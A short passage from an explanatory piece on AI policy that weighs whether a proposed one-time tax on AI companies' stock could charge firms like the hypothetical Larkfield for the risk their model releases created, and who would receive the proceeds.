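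Senator Sanders's proposed one-time tax on AI companies' stock comes nearest to charging for the past, because the stock's value partly reflects what the companies have already done. If Larkfield and the newcomer were alike except for Larkfield's extra $5 billion, a 10 percent tax would take about $500 million more from Larkfield. But it would take as much from a third company that had earned $5 billion from a perfectly safe model. To make the tax compensate for risk, Congress would have to adjust it for the danger each company had created, which would require estimates that nobody has yet produced.

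It would also have to decide who receives the money. Larkfield's release exposed about eight billion people, and a fund that paid only Americans would leave out roughly 96 percent of them.
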